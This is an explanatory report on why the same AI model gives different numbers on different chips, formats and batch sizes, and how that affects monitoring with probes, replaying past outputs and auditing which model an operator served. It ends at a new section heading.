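# How computing hardware affects the interpretability and auditability of AI models

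## What monitoring, replay and audit need from a chip

Companies run large AI models on accelerators, chips that do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks quickly. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, called its weights, but the same weights and input often give different results on these chips. The result can depend on the chip model, the number of bits per value and even other customers' requests sharing the chip. Usually only the last few digits of the computed values differ, though occasionally the output text changes too. Most users never notice these differences, but they matter when someone wants to read a model's internal state, repeat an old computation or check an operator's account of what it ran.

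Suppose a bank buys its loan-refusal letters from a company, the operator, that runs a language model. An applicant disputes the reasons in her letter, and an auditor investigates. He wants to read the model's internal values from when it wrote the letter, to check whether something improper, such as the applicant's postcode, influenced it. Monitoring is the same kind of reading, done live by software on every request. The auditor also wants to recompute the letter from the same input, which is called replay. Finally, he wants to confirm that the letter came from the model named in the contract, since the operator would save money by secretly using a smaller one.

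### Explaining a model and establishing what it computed

Interpretability is the attempt to explain what a model's internal values mean, while auditability is about whether an outsider has the evidence to establish what happened. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. Documentation and access to logs matter a great deal under this definition. *From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in finance, counts a decision as auditable only if someone can reconstruct it and verify it afterwards, which presupposes that a second run at least supports the same decision. An operator with thorough documentation, but whose model gives different reasons for the same refusal when rerun, could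 meet the first definition and would fail the second. The hardware questions arise mainly under the second definition.

Exact replay helps interpretability only by supplying trustworthy data. If the operator did not save the model's internal values when it produced the disputed letter, an auditor can get them only by running the model again. An exact rerun assures the auditor that the values are the ones that produced that letter rather than a similar one, but it does not explain what they mean.

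Conversely, interpretability methods can uncover information inside a model without authenticating which computation produced a given output, as Belay (2026) points out in *Towards Computational Provenance*. He built small networks that must compute two intermediate states to solve an arithmetic problem. Each state is a number from 0 to 15, and the answer is the second state's remainder after division by 8. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), the states are 4 and 5 and the answer is 5. When Belay overwrote the first state with 12, the second became 13, and the answer was still 5. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell the two runs apart. In his experiment, they could be distinguished because trusted recording equipment logged each state with a cryptographic tag. These are toy networks built to illustrate the problem, but in larger models too, a matching output is weaker evidence than a matching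 computation.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a single step of text generation. The model represents each token of the text so far as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors in turn. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives every possible next token a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, either by a pseudo-random draw or by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The software then adds the token to the text, and the step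 repeats.

Nearly all the work in a step is matrix multiplication, and a matrix multiplication is a great many sums of products. Each output number has the form

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_K w_K

where the x's are activations, the w's are weights and K may be 4,096 or more. A chip gets through this quickly by working in parallel. Many cores compute different output numbers at once, or several cores share one long sum and combine their partial results at the end. To add 100 numbers, for instance, a small program on the chip (a kernel) may add five groups of 20 and then add the five subtotals. The order in which the chip adds everything up is the reduction order.

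Operators also process requests in batches. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each new token, and this takes longer than the arithmetic, so it is more efficient to serve dozens of customers with each fetch. Servers add new requests to the batch and remove finished ones between steps. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the shape of a batch therefore depends on arrival times, prompt lengths and how much of each answer has been generated. The applicant's letter may have shared the chip with three other requests when the model began writing it and thirty by the time it finished.

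A request also passes through two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, since they are already known. In decoding, it adds one token per request per step. The matrices have many rows in prefill and few in decoding, and engineers often use different kernels for the two, which complicates replay. An auditor who already has the output can save a lot of time by running the prompt and output through the model together, as if both were prompt, but the matrix shapes then differ from those in the original run, and the reduction order may differ too.

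### Reading activations

Saving a model's activations takes a lot of storage. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 131,000 numbers per token, counting only one vector per layer. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 1,000-token letter take up about 260 megabytes. An operator with millions of customers will prefer to extract something smaller while the model runs.

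The usual tool for that is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property, such as deception or a harmful request. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the best-studied kind, the linear probe, as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The monitor raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. Researchers first used probes to find out what information sits where in a network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they became safety monitors, partly because a probe reuses activations the model has already computed, whereas a text-based monitor needs a second language model to read the output. Anthropic has combined linear probes with other classifiers in safeguards meant for production,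 according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026).

A probe answers a question that someone has thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more exploratory. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of "features" from a much larger set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b a constant vector, each d a fixed direction and each f the strength of that feature on this input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAE is trained to minimize its reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature strengths, so only a small fraction of features are active on most inputs. People then look at which inputs activate a feature and try to name it. The reconstruction is approximate even when every bit of x is exact.

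### Number formats and the order of addition

Chips store most of these values as floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. A sign bit gives plus or minus, the exponent bits set the scale, and the fraction bits hold the digits. More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits increase the precision. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the bits and ranges of the floating-point formats in the table; the integer rows and the last column follow from the bit counts.

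| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Approximate range | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | ±3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | ±3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | ±65,504 | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 1 / 4 / 3 | ±448 | 0.125 |
| INT8 | 8-bit integer | −128 to 127, times a scale | set by the scale |
| INT4 | 4-bit integer | −8 to 7, times a scale | set by the scale |

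BF16, a common choice for language models, keeps the range of FP32 but only two or three decimal digits of precision. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, as in the formats further down the table. With INT4 and a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.37 becomes the integer 7, which stands for 0.35. The quantized model is smaller and cheaper to run, but strictly speaking it is a different model. An auditor who has to decide whether the operator served the contracted model therefore needs to know which format the contract refers to.

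Every format has gaps between neighbouring values, so a chip has to round after an addition, and this makes the order of addition matter. Badash and colleagues give an example in FP16 with a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65503. FP16 cannot represent that number because its values at that size are 32 apart, so the sum rounds back to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Neither calculation is faulty. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the result of each addition exactly, but changing the order changes the intermediate roundings. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that eight numbers whose true sum is zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the running total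 fits. However, many systems with INT4 weights convert them back to floating point before multiplying, so their sums can still depend on order.

A discrepancy in the last digit can change the generated text when the two most probable next tokens are nearly tied. Rounding may put "income" ahead in one run and "debts" ahead in the other, after which the two runs continue from different texts.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

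People who say that a model is "deterministic" may mean any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same computation, repeated on the same hardware and software with the same batch shape, gives identical bits. A kernel loses this property if its parallel threads use atomic adds to update a shared total in whatever order they arrive. One of NVIDIA's software libraries offers three modes for sums: a fast mode that permits atomic adds and whose results may vary slightly from run to run, a default mode that gives identical results on the same GPU, and a mode that gives identical results across different GPUs.

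Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the chip processes with it. Thinking Machines show that a GPU computation can be deterministic from run to run without being batch-invariant. They multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits each time. In another test, they multiplied the first row of a matrix on its own, then the whole 2,048-row matrix, and compared the first row of the results. The two should be mathematically equal, but they differed by up to 1,669, and would differ by the same amount on every repetition. The gap is so large in large part because the test data, evenly spaced from −1,000 to 1,000, produce huge positive and negative products that mostly cancel. *CoRun* defines a batch-invariant kernel slightly more strictly, requiring that the result not depend on the token's position in the batch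 either. To test for batch invariance, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) runs one prompt at varying batch sizes and checks that the outputs stay identical.

To the customer, this failure looks random. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no customer controls what others send. Thinking Machines considers varying load the main reason public language-model services give varying answers under greedy decoding, and adds that services on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem. Tests with whole models are consistent with this explanation. In *BlockLock* (2026), repeated runs of a request agreed completely on each of three GPU models when the request ran alone on the chip, while ordinary batching with other requests produced variation on some datasets and none on others.

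Cross-hardware reproducibility means that different chip models give identical bits for the same computation. Batch invariance does not guarantee it. The widely used open-source inference server vLLM has a beta setting, described in its *Batch Invariance* documentation, that makes a model's output independent of batch size and request order on supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. But vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees this only on the same hardware and the same version of the software. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) attribute this limit to the usual batch-invariant kernels, which still depend on the GPU's architecture, including the undocumented internal arithmetic of its matrix units. General-purpose frameworks guarantee even less. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) warns that results may differ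 between a CPU and a GPU even with identical random seeds.

The auditor's three jobs need these properties to different degrees. Live monitoring strictly needs none of them. A probe reads whatever the chip has just computed, so it needs access to the activations, and their values must be close enough to those it was trained on. Replay needs run-to-run determinism, plus either batch invariance or a record of the other requests that ran on the chip alongside the disputed one. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that real systems need determinism only for selected tasks, such as auditing, and can leave it off for the rest. That works for a planned evaluation but helps less with a complaint, because nobody knew when the model wrote the letter that the applicant would dispute it.

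Replay also needs things that no chip can supply. Hydari and Iqbal list the random-number state, the exact text the model received, any documents it retrieved and the replies from outside tools. The prompt template of Llama 3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight had different inputs. This alone produced up to 37.6% apparent divergence between GPUs where there would otherwise have been none.

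Checking which model the operator ran is harder still, because the auditor may not own the same type of chip and cannot rely on the operator's word about the rest of the setup. If honest runs gave identical results on all hardware, any mismatch would prove that something was wrong. Without that guarantee, Badash and colleagues note, an honest computation may fail a bit-for-bit comparison, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for honest rounding differences might give a dishonest operator room to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes using statistical "signatures", which do not require identical bits, to confirm that the model in service is the one the auditors examined. At the least demanding of its four audit levels, auditors get only interface access to the models and some non-public information, so they would normally be unable to see the activations.

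### The chips

How much an auditor can monitor, replay and check depends on the chip's design. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel on general-purpose cores and does most matrix multiplication on tensor cores, which multiply small tiles of a matrix and sum the products in an order fixed in the hardware. A TPU passes numbers through a large grid of cells that multiply and add. On a statically scheduled chip, such as Groq's, a compiler sets the clock cycle of each operation before the run. An analog chip stores weights as physical quantities, such as electrical conductances, and adds by combining currents, which introduces noise into the sum. A neuromorphic chip, modelled loosely on the brain, computes with brief pulses between artificial neurons. A hard-wired chip has one model's weights built into its circuits, so an operator can't switch to a cheaper model without replacing the chip.

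## Analysis of the arithmetic: why the same model gives different numbers

One activation from the disputed letter is a sum of 4,096 products that one layer computes for one token. The sum has a single exact value, but on a real machine several levels of software and hardware each fix part of the order of addition, and rounding happens at every level. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces these levels through NVIDIA GPUs closely enough to predict, using an ordinary CPU, every bit of a small model's intermediate values.

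### From several chips to one instruction

Large models often do not fit on one chip. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its activations to the next chip. Each sum is still computed on one chip, and Cankaya got identical results from Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100 GPUs. Tensor parallelism instead splits individual weight matrices across chips. If four chips each hold the weights for a quarter of the 4,096 products, each chip adds up 1,024 products, and the chips then combine the four partial sums. With eight chips, the same model has eight partial sums to combine, so the rounding may differ.

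Within a chip, a software library divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. Thinking Machines gives the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 output divided into 64 tiles of 128 × 128. An H100 GPU has 132 cores, so more than half would be idle. To use them, the library can apply split-K, which divides each sum among several cores and adds their partial results afterwards (K is the length of the sum). With two cores per tile, one core might add products 1 to 2,048 and the other 2,049 to 4,096. The tile size alone need not change any sum, but it determines how many cores have work, and therefore whether splitting the sums is worthwhile.

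A core adds its products in groups by issuing tensor-core instructions, each of which adds one group to a running total and returns the new total. On an A100, a common instruction adds 16 products in two blocks of eight. Software can choose the instructions and their sequence, but the hardware fixes the order of addition within each one. Without split-K, computing the activation takes a chain of 256 such instructions, or 512 block sums, and each block sum starts from the rounded result of the one before.

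The final total is an FP32 number, which the chip usually rounds to BF16 before storing it for the next operation. This rounding often removes a discrepancy from the earlier stages. For example, totals of 1.001 and 1.002 both become 1. But rounding can also enlarge a discrepancy. Totals of 1.0039 and 1.0040 lie on either side of the halfway point between 1 and the next BF16 number, so they become 1 and 1.0078, which makes the difference between them almost 80 times larger.

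### Inside the tensor core

NVIDIA's documentation, as quoted in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, doesn't specify the order in which tensor cores add numbers or how they round. Researchers have had to infer both by testing the hardware with carefully chosen numbers. Badash and colleagues had an A100-generation tensor core add the products 1 and −1, which cancel, and a tiny third product. A third product of 2⁻²⁴ appeared in the result, but one of 2⁻²⁵ did not. Nor did one of 0.75 × 2⁻²⁴, which rounding to the nearest value would have raised to 2⁻²⁴. The hardware therefore truncates, dropping the extra bits without rounding.

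Tests like this one indicate that a tensor core computes a block sum as follows. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly. It then finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total, and shifts the other terms right to match that exponent. The shifted terms must fit in a fixed-width window, so the tensor core truncates any bits beyond the window's right-hand edge. It then adds the terms as integers and converts the sum to FP32, again by truncation. The A100's window is 26 bits wide, with two bits for the integer part and 24 for the fraction.

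Shuffling the products within a block doesn't change the result, because integer addition gives the same total in any order. The result depends on which products share a block and how large the running total is when they are added. A small product contributes to the total when grouped with other small ones but is lost when grouped with a very large one.

The windows differ between chips. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built software models of the tensor cores in eleven NVIDIA GPUs and refined them against the real hardware, using up to ten million random inputs at a time. Five of the GPUs show the pattern:

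| GPU | FP16/BF16: products per block | FP16/BF16: fraction bits in window | FP8: products per block | FP8: fraction bits in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported | not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported | not supported |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports widths of 24, 25 and 26 bits for the V100, A100 and H100, which match the table if one counts a single integer bit. Chips from other makers add further variants. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) modelled ten GPU architectures, eight of them from NVIDIA, and found distinct and undocumented arithmetic.

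Some of these differences are hard to predict from the inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 and two copies of 2⁻²³ on a V100. The small terms survived when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 but vanished when it came from 1 × 2.25. The tensor core does not normalise a product before aligning it, so 1.5 × 1.5 keeps a smaller exponent than 1 × 2.25, which leaves room for one more bit on the right. The H100 also has two routes for multiplying FP8 numbers, so two programs can get different sums from the same inputs on the same chip. One instruction uses the FP8 circuits, with the 13 fraction bits in the table, while another converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the more precise FP16 circuits.

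Badash and colleagues illustrate the differences between GPUs with a sum of four FP16 products:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 + (−65504) × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is about 0.002. The reported results are 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. On the L40S, the largest term, 65504, has an exponent of 15, so the last of the window's 24 fraction bits is worth 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Both 0.001 terms are smaller than that, so the tensor core truncates them to zero. The large terms then cancel, leaving 0.

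The A100 result is harder to explain, because the same calculation also gives 0 for the A100. Khattak and Mikaitis found the two GPUs' FP16 tensor cores identical, and Badash and colleagues conclude elsewhere in their paper that the L40S generation follows the A100's structure. An H100, with one more fraction bit, would keep 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00098) of each small term and return 0.00195, which prints as 0.0020. A kernel that cancelled the two large products first would also return 0.0020. The example shows how one extra bit or a different order of addition can make a zero result nonzero, but it is weak evidence that these two GPUs differ.

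### Exponentials, square roots and new software versions

Some discrepancies come from operations other than addition. In attention, where a token's vector draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, the model uses exponentials to turn scores into weights. Normalization, which keeps vectors at a steady scale, divides by a square root. GPUs compute these functions in separate circuits, using lookup tables that differ between architectures. Cankaya found that the circuits' results are repeatable but differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last place. The IEEE standard permits this because it requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic but not for functions like the exponential. Models also use sines and cosines to encode a token's position, and NVIDIA's mathematical library computes these slightly differently from a CPU's. An auditor who replays a GPU computation on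 a CPU would therefore get different numbers even if every sum ran in the original order.

A software update can change the results on the same chip. *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes the manual for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. In the manual, NVIDIA guarantees identical bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but only within one version of the toolkit. For another of its libraries, NVIDIA warns that the spacing of a matrix in memory or the number of threads may also change the bits.

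Cankaya compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, on A100s. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical activations, consistent with release notes that list no changes for that GPU. But between 11.8 and 12.1, the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 1 to 5%, because the newer library selected different kernels and the discrepancies accumulated through the layers. In his experiments, number format mattered most, followed by the choice of attention software and then the GPU model. Batch size and the division of the model among chips mattered less. Batch size gets more attention because it changes from one moment to the next, while the other factors stay fixed until an engineer changes them.

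### Why batch size changes the order of addition

During decoding, each request contributes one row to the activation matrix, so a batch of four requests produces four rows and a batch of 32 produces 32. A tensor-core instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on either batch, so the library picks a smaller instruction, which may add in a different order. According to Thinking Machines, the fastest kernels for a single request usually don't use tensor cores. Fewer rows also mean fewer tiles, which makes split-K more attractive. It makes sense to choose the fastest option for each matrix shape, since all of them compute the same mathematical sum.

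Attention has a second long sum, over all the earlier tokens in the text. During decoding there is little else to divide among the cores, so some kernels split these tokens into pieces and compute a partial sum for each. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) reproduces code from one such kernel, which uses the batch size to calculate the number of pieces. If more requests join the batch, the number of pieces changes, and so does the order of addition for the requests already in it.

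Besides varying the batch size, servers may change the shapes by processing a long prompt in chunks, or by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. *Vosti* (2026) lists both among the scheduling decisions that should affect only speed but can also affect results. Thinking Machines describe how chunking can do this. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored tokens separately from new ones. With 80 stored and 48 new tokens, it needs five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs four.

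None of this is random, because the same set of shapes leads to the same set of kernels. The content of the other requests is irrelevant, and the words in neighbouring requests never affected the result in Cankaya's experiments. A request's place in the batch usually doesn't matter either. *LLM-42* explains that this is because a matrix kernel applies the same reduction order to every row. Thinking Machines mention an exception called stream-K, which splits the sums differently for different tiles to balance the load.

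If kernel choice is the cause, the discrepancies should take only a few fixed forms and should sometimes be absent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) observed both in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, which ran the same token sequences alone and in batches on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the library used one reduction order for all three. With sequences of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any batch size tested. With sequences of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered about 54% of the steps and batches of 32 altered none. Cankaya also saw the effect of batch size disappear in prefill above roughly 4,000 tokens, where the matrices are so large that the library uses the same kernels for every batch size. An operator who tested only at such a length would wrongly conclude that its server was batch-invariant.

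### The argument over the cause

For years, the usual explanation for varying answers was that a GPU's threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of addition varies at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) still lists thread scheduling as one reason the order of computation can change.

When a kernel uses atomic adds, two identical runs can give different totals because threads can add to the shared total in a different order each time. That order depends on which threads are waiting for memory, what the caches hold and whether a hot chip has slowed its clock.

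In September 2025 Thinking Machines argued that this mechanism has almost nothing to do with language-model serving, because the forward pass (the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token) typically contains no atomic adds. Engineers rarely need them because there are usually enough separate sums to give each core its own. Where several cores do share a sum, a final step can combine their partial results in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The varying factor is the load on the server, which changes the batch size.

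As evidence, they sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical. This experiment alone does not rule out atomic adds as the cause, since the replacement kernels would have removed those too. Cankaya's results are better evidence because he left the standard software unmodified. He held the batch size and the rest of the setup fixed, and got identical bits on repeated runs of models from several families. If threads had been racing to add to shared totals, the results would have varied even with a fixed batch size. Different physical GPUs of the same model also agreed, which rules out manufacturing variation.

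So for inference on NVIDIA GPUs, the newer explanation is better supported. It is less certain how much of the variation in commercial services comes from batch size, because these experiments ran on the researchers' own or rented machines. A commercial service may also send a request to a different type of GPU or update its software.

Thinking Machines extend their claim to CPUs and TPUs by reasoning that any processor will have the same problem if its software picks a reduction order to suit the batch size. CPUs do show order effects. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that the company's matrix routines may give slightly different results from run to run because the order of internal operations can change, though this warning concerns repeated runs, not batch size. However, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that an Apple computer's graphics software gave bit-identical results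 with and without batching, at shapes where NVIDIA's did not. They conclude only that batch invariance for this kind of operation is an implementation choice and that floating-point arithmetic does not rule it out.

The older explanation still holds in some cases. Cankaya ran Qwen 3 8B with weights quantized to integers by the GPTQ method. Repeated runs matched exactly with one kernel for converting the weights back to floating point (dequantization) but diverged with another, and he found the atomic adds in the second kernel's source code. He also traced the varying results of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a much larger model, to its INT4 dequantization. An operator could therefore lose run-to-run determinism by changing one setting, without changing the model.

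Atomic adds are also used in training, where the computer runs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, adding many contributions into the same totals. Common versions of the backward pass in FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, rely on atomic adds. Alternatives without them exist, but Thinking Machines estimated that one needs 40% more arithmetic. Cankaya adds that developers of frontier models already prefer deterministic training methods for stability.

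The cause matters to the auditor of the bank's letter because he can reproduce a batch size if the operator records it, but not the order in which threads reached an atomic add. Nobody records that order, and he could not impose it on another chip even if they did.

### From a rounding difference to a different letter

Most of these discrepancies do not change the generated text. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, so a discrepancy matters only if it changes which token ranks first. If the best candidate scores 12.5 and the runner-up 10, a rounding difference of 0.1 changes nothing. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call the gap between the top two scores g and the change in that gap caused by batching δ. The token flips when g + δ falls below zero, which requires both a small gap and a change that favors the second token.

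They compared 32,640 next-token decisions in FP16 between runs alone and runs in batches of 32, and found 62 flips. All 62 occurred where the gap was below 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of the decisions. Repeating a run alone, as a control, produced no flips. Cooper and colleagues summarize similar findings by Yuan and colleagues on larger models: where two runs diverge, the probabilities of the top two tokens typically differ by a fraction of a percent.

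The number format largely determines how close two candidates' scores must be for rounding to change which one is chosen. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart and FP16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, because FP16 has three more fraction bits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest changes in the gap between the candidates' scores matched these spacings, and that 99.9% of the changes in both formats were no larger than six steps. In BF16, two candidates whose exact scores differ by 0.02 may receive the same score, and the software's tie-breaking rule then picks the token. With BF16 on one GPU, batching changed the gap in about half of the decisions but changed the chosen token in only 1%. Two runs can therefore produce the same text from slightly different activations, so an auditor can't assume that matching text means matching internal values.

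Small numerical differences can change the output even when the software samples tokens at random and reuses the same pseudo-random numbers. If a draw lands very close to the boundary between two tokens, a small shift in the probabilities can change which one the software picks.

A single changed token can change everything after it. In Thinking Machines' experiment, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, and the numerical difference behind the split was tiny, but from then on the model was continuing two different texts, each with its own points where the top tokens were nearly tied.

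Longer outputs are more likely to contain a flip. At the FP16 rate of 62 in 32,640, a 1,000-token letter would have roughly an 85% chance of containing at least one, assuming each decision is independent. In the bank's case, the rest of the letter might then justify a different reason for the refusal. When a model controls other software, a flip can change more than wording. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support system that may check an account, issue a refund or pass the case to a person. If a near-tie flips at the token that selects the action, the two runs also receive different replies from the outside tools, and restoring the original arithmetic from that point on would not make the runs match again.

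## Repeat-run experiments on GPUs: how much outputs vary

The same model can repeat an answer bit for bit or give dozens of different ones, depending on how much of the setup stays fixed between runs. Researchers have measured this by rerunning a model and changing one condition at a time. The better experiments also rerun the model with nothing changed, to check whether the outputs would have differed anyway.

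### Runs with nothing changed

Cankaya ran the most extensive controls. He rented GPUs from two cloud companies and used unmodified vLLM and the Hugging Face Transformers library, with no determinism settings turned on. His prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. He compared two runs by computing the L2 distance between the same vector in each (the square root of the summed squared differences), which is zero only if every number matches. When he compared text generation under different conditions, he used teacher forcing, which means he fed both runs the same tokens regardless of what each would have generated, so that a difference in one token could not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

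The distance was zero when he fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the quantization format and its kernel, the number of GPUs sharing each weight matrix, and the batch size. His tests covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from BF16 down to INT4. Some of the models ran on several GPUs with about 120,000 tokens of text. However, vLLM's public interface exposes only token probabilities, so his evidence about internal activations comes from the Transformers library, which companies are less likely to use for serving customers.

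The only exceptions were the integer-weight models whose dequantization kernels use atomic adds, described in the previous section. Qwen 3 8B gave identical results when quantized by another method, AWQ, so integer weights alone were not enough to cause the problem.

A smaller study, *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026), had the same result. It reran 60 prompts on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and got the same text all 60 times while about eight unrelated jobs were using the machine. Sharing a chip with other programs evidently doesn't change the arithmetic the way sharing a batch with other requests does.

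Cankaya also tested whether different GPUs give the same results. He ran a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products, and each product gave the same result every time. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, and two versions of the H100 matched each other and the newer H200. All other pairs differed. He attributes the differences to architecture, but the A40 and the A100 gave different results even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. An auditor with an H200 might therefore be able to reproduce a letter that the bank's supplier generated on an H100, but should test the pair first rather than assume that GPUs of the same generation match.

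### Changing only the shape of the batch

Khan and Kumar R's main experiment ran 150 mathematics and science questions in BF16, with answers of up to 128 tokens. They produced the reference answers by running each prompt alone and generating one token at a time. Processing four prompts together changed 69% of the answers. Padding a prompt with blank tokens, so that its length was a multiple of 64, changed 68%, even though no other request was in the batch. Letting the model check four drafted tokens in one pass changed 60%.

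The share of answers that diverged depends heavily on answer length. With drafted tokens, 32% had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. The length limit cut off 124 of the 150 reference answers, so full-length answers would presumably have diverged more often.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got similar numbers from another small model. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 54% of answers, which averaged about 119 tokens. They also compared number formats on 32,640 single-token decisions and found 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. At the BF16 rate, a 128-token answer would have about a 72% chance of containing a flip if the decisions were independent. That is close to the 69% that Khan and Kumar R observed, though partly by luck, since the models and texts were different.

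The two studies also agree on how close the top two scores must be for repeated runs to diverge. In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, every first divergence occurred where these scores were at most 0.375 apart, which was true of 11% of positions. For scores between 8 and 16, a gap of 0.375 is six steps of the BF16 format. The same six-step limit covered 99.9% of the changes Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured.

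Changing the batch size does not always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of itself, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 produced different text, starting at token 58. The test shows that batching can change an answer, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often.

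Cankaya found groups of batch sizes that gave identical outputs. During decoding, for example, batches of four and five sometimes gave the same results. For a given text length, the groups were the same whatever the prompt, but such groups became rarer as the text grew. Khan and Kumar R saw the same pattern when they varied the number of tokens per pass. Passes of two and three tokens gave identical scores, and so did passes of four, five and six, but none of these matched the one-token pass at any of 2,459 positions. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a successful replay that the recorded batch size was correct. If the operator recorded a batch size of five when it was really four, the replay might still match.

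A difference can also persist after the batch that caused it. As a model generates text, it caches vectors for earlier tokens and reuses them at every later step. Khan and Kumar R found that cache entries written during a pass that processed several tokens at once made later results about as noisy as those of the pass itself. Returning to one token at a time did not restore the reference results. To reproduce even the end of an output, an auditor needs to know the batch sizes used from the beginning.

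### Leaving the batch to the server

Thinking Machines generated 1,000 greedy completions of 1,000 tokens each with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a much larger model than most in these experiments. The runs produced 80 different answers when the batch was not controlled, but were all identical with batch-invariant kernels. Without those kernels, the most common answer appeared only 78 times, and two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. The answers first split at token 103, into only two versions, so nearly all the variety arose later.

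The figure of 80 comes from one prompt, an open-ended request about a physicist's life, which can be answered in many different wordings. A request for a date or a yes-or-no decision would lead to far fewer near-ties.

Sending the same requests again may not reproduce a batch, even on a private server. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, explains that vLLM sizes its cache at start-up according to how much GPU memory is free. If another program is using some of that memory, the server may group the same requests differently, which changes the order of addition.

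### Changing the GPUs and the number format

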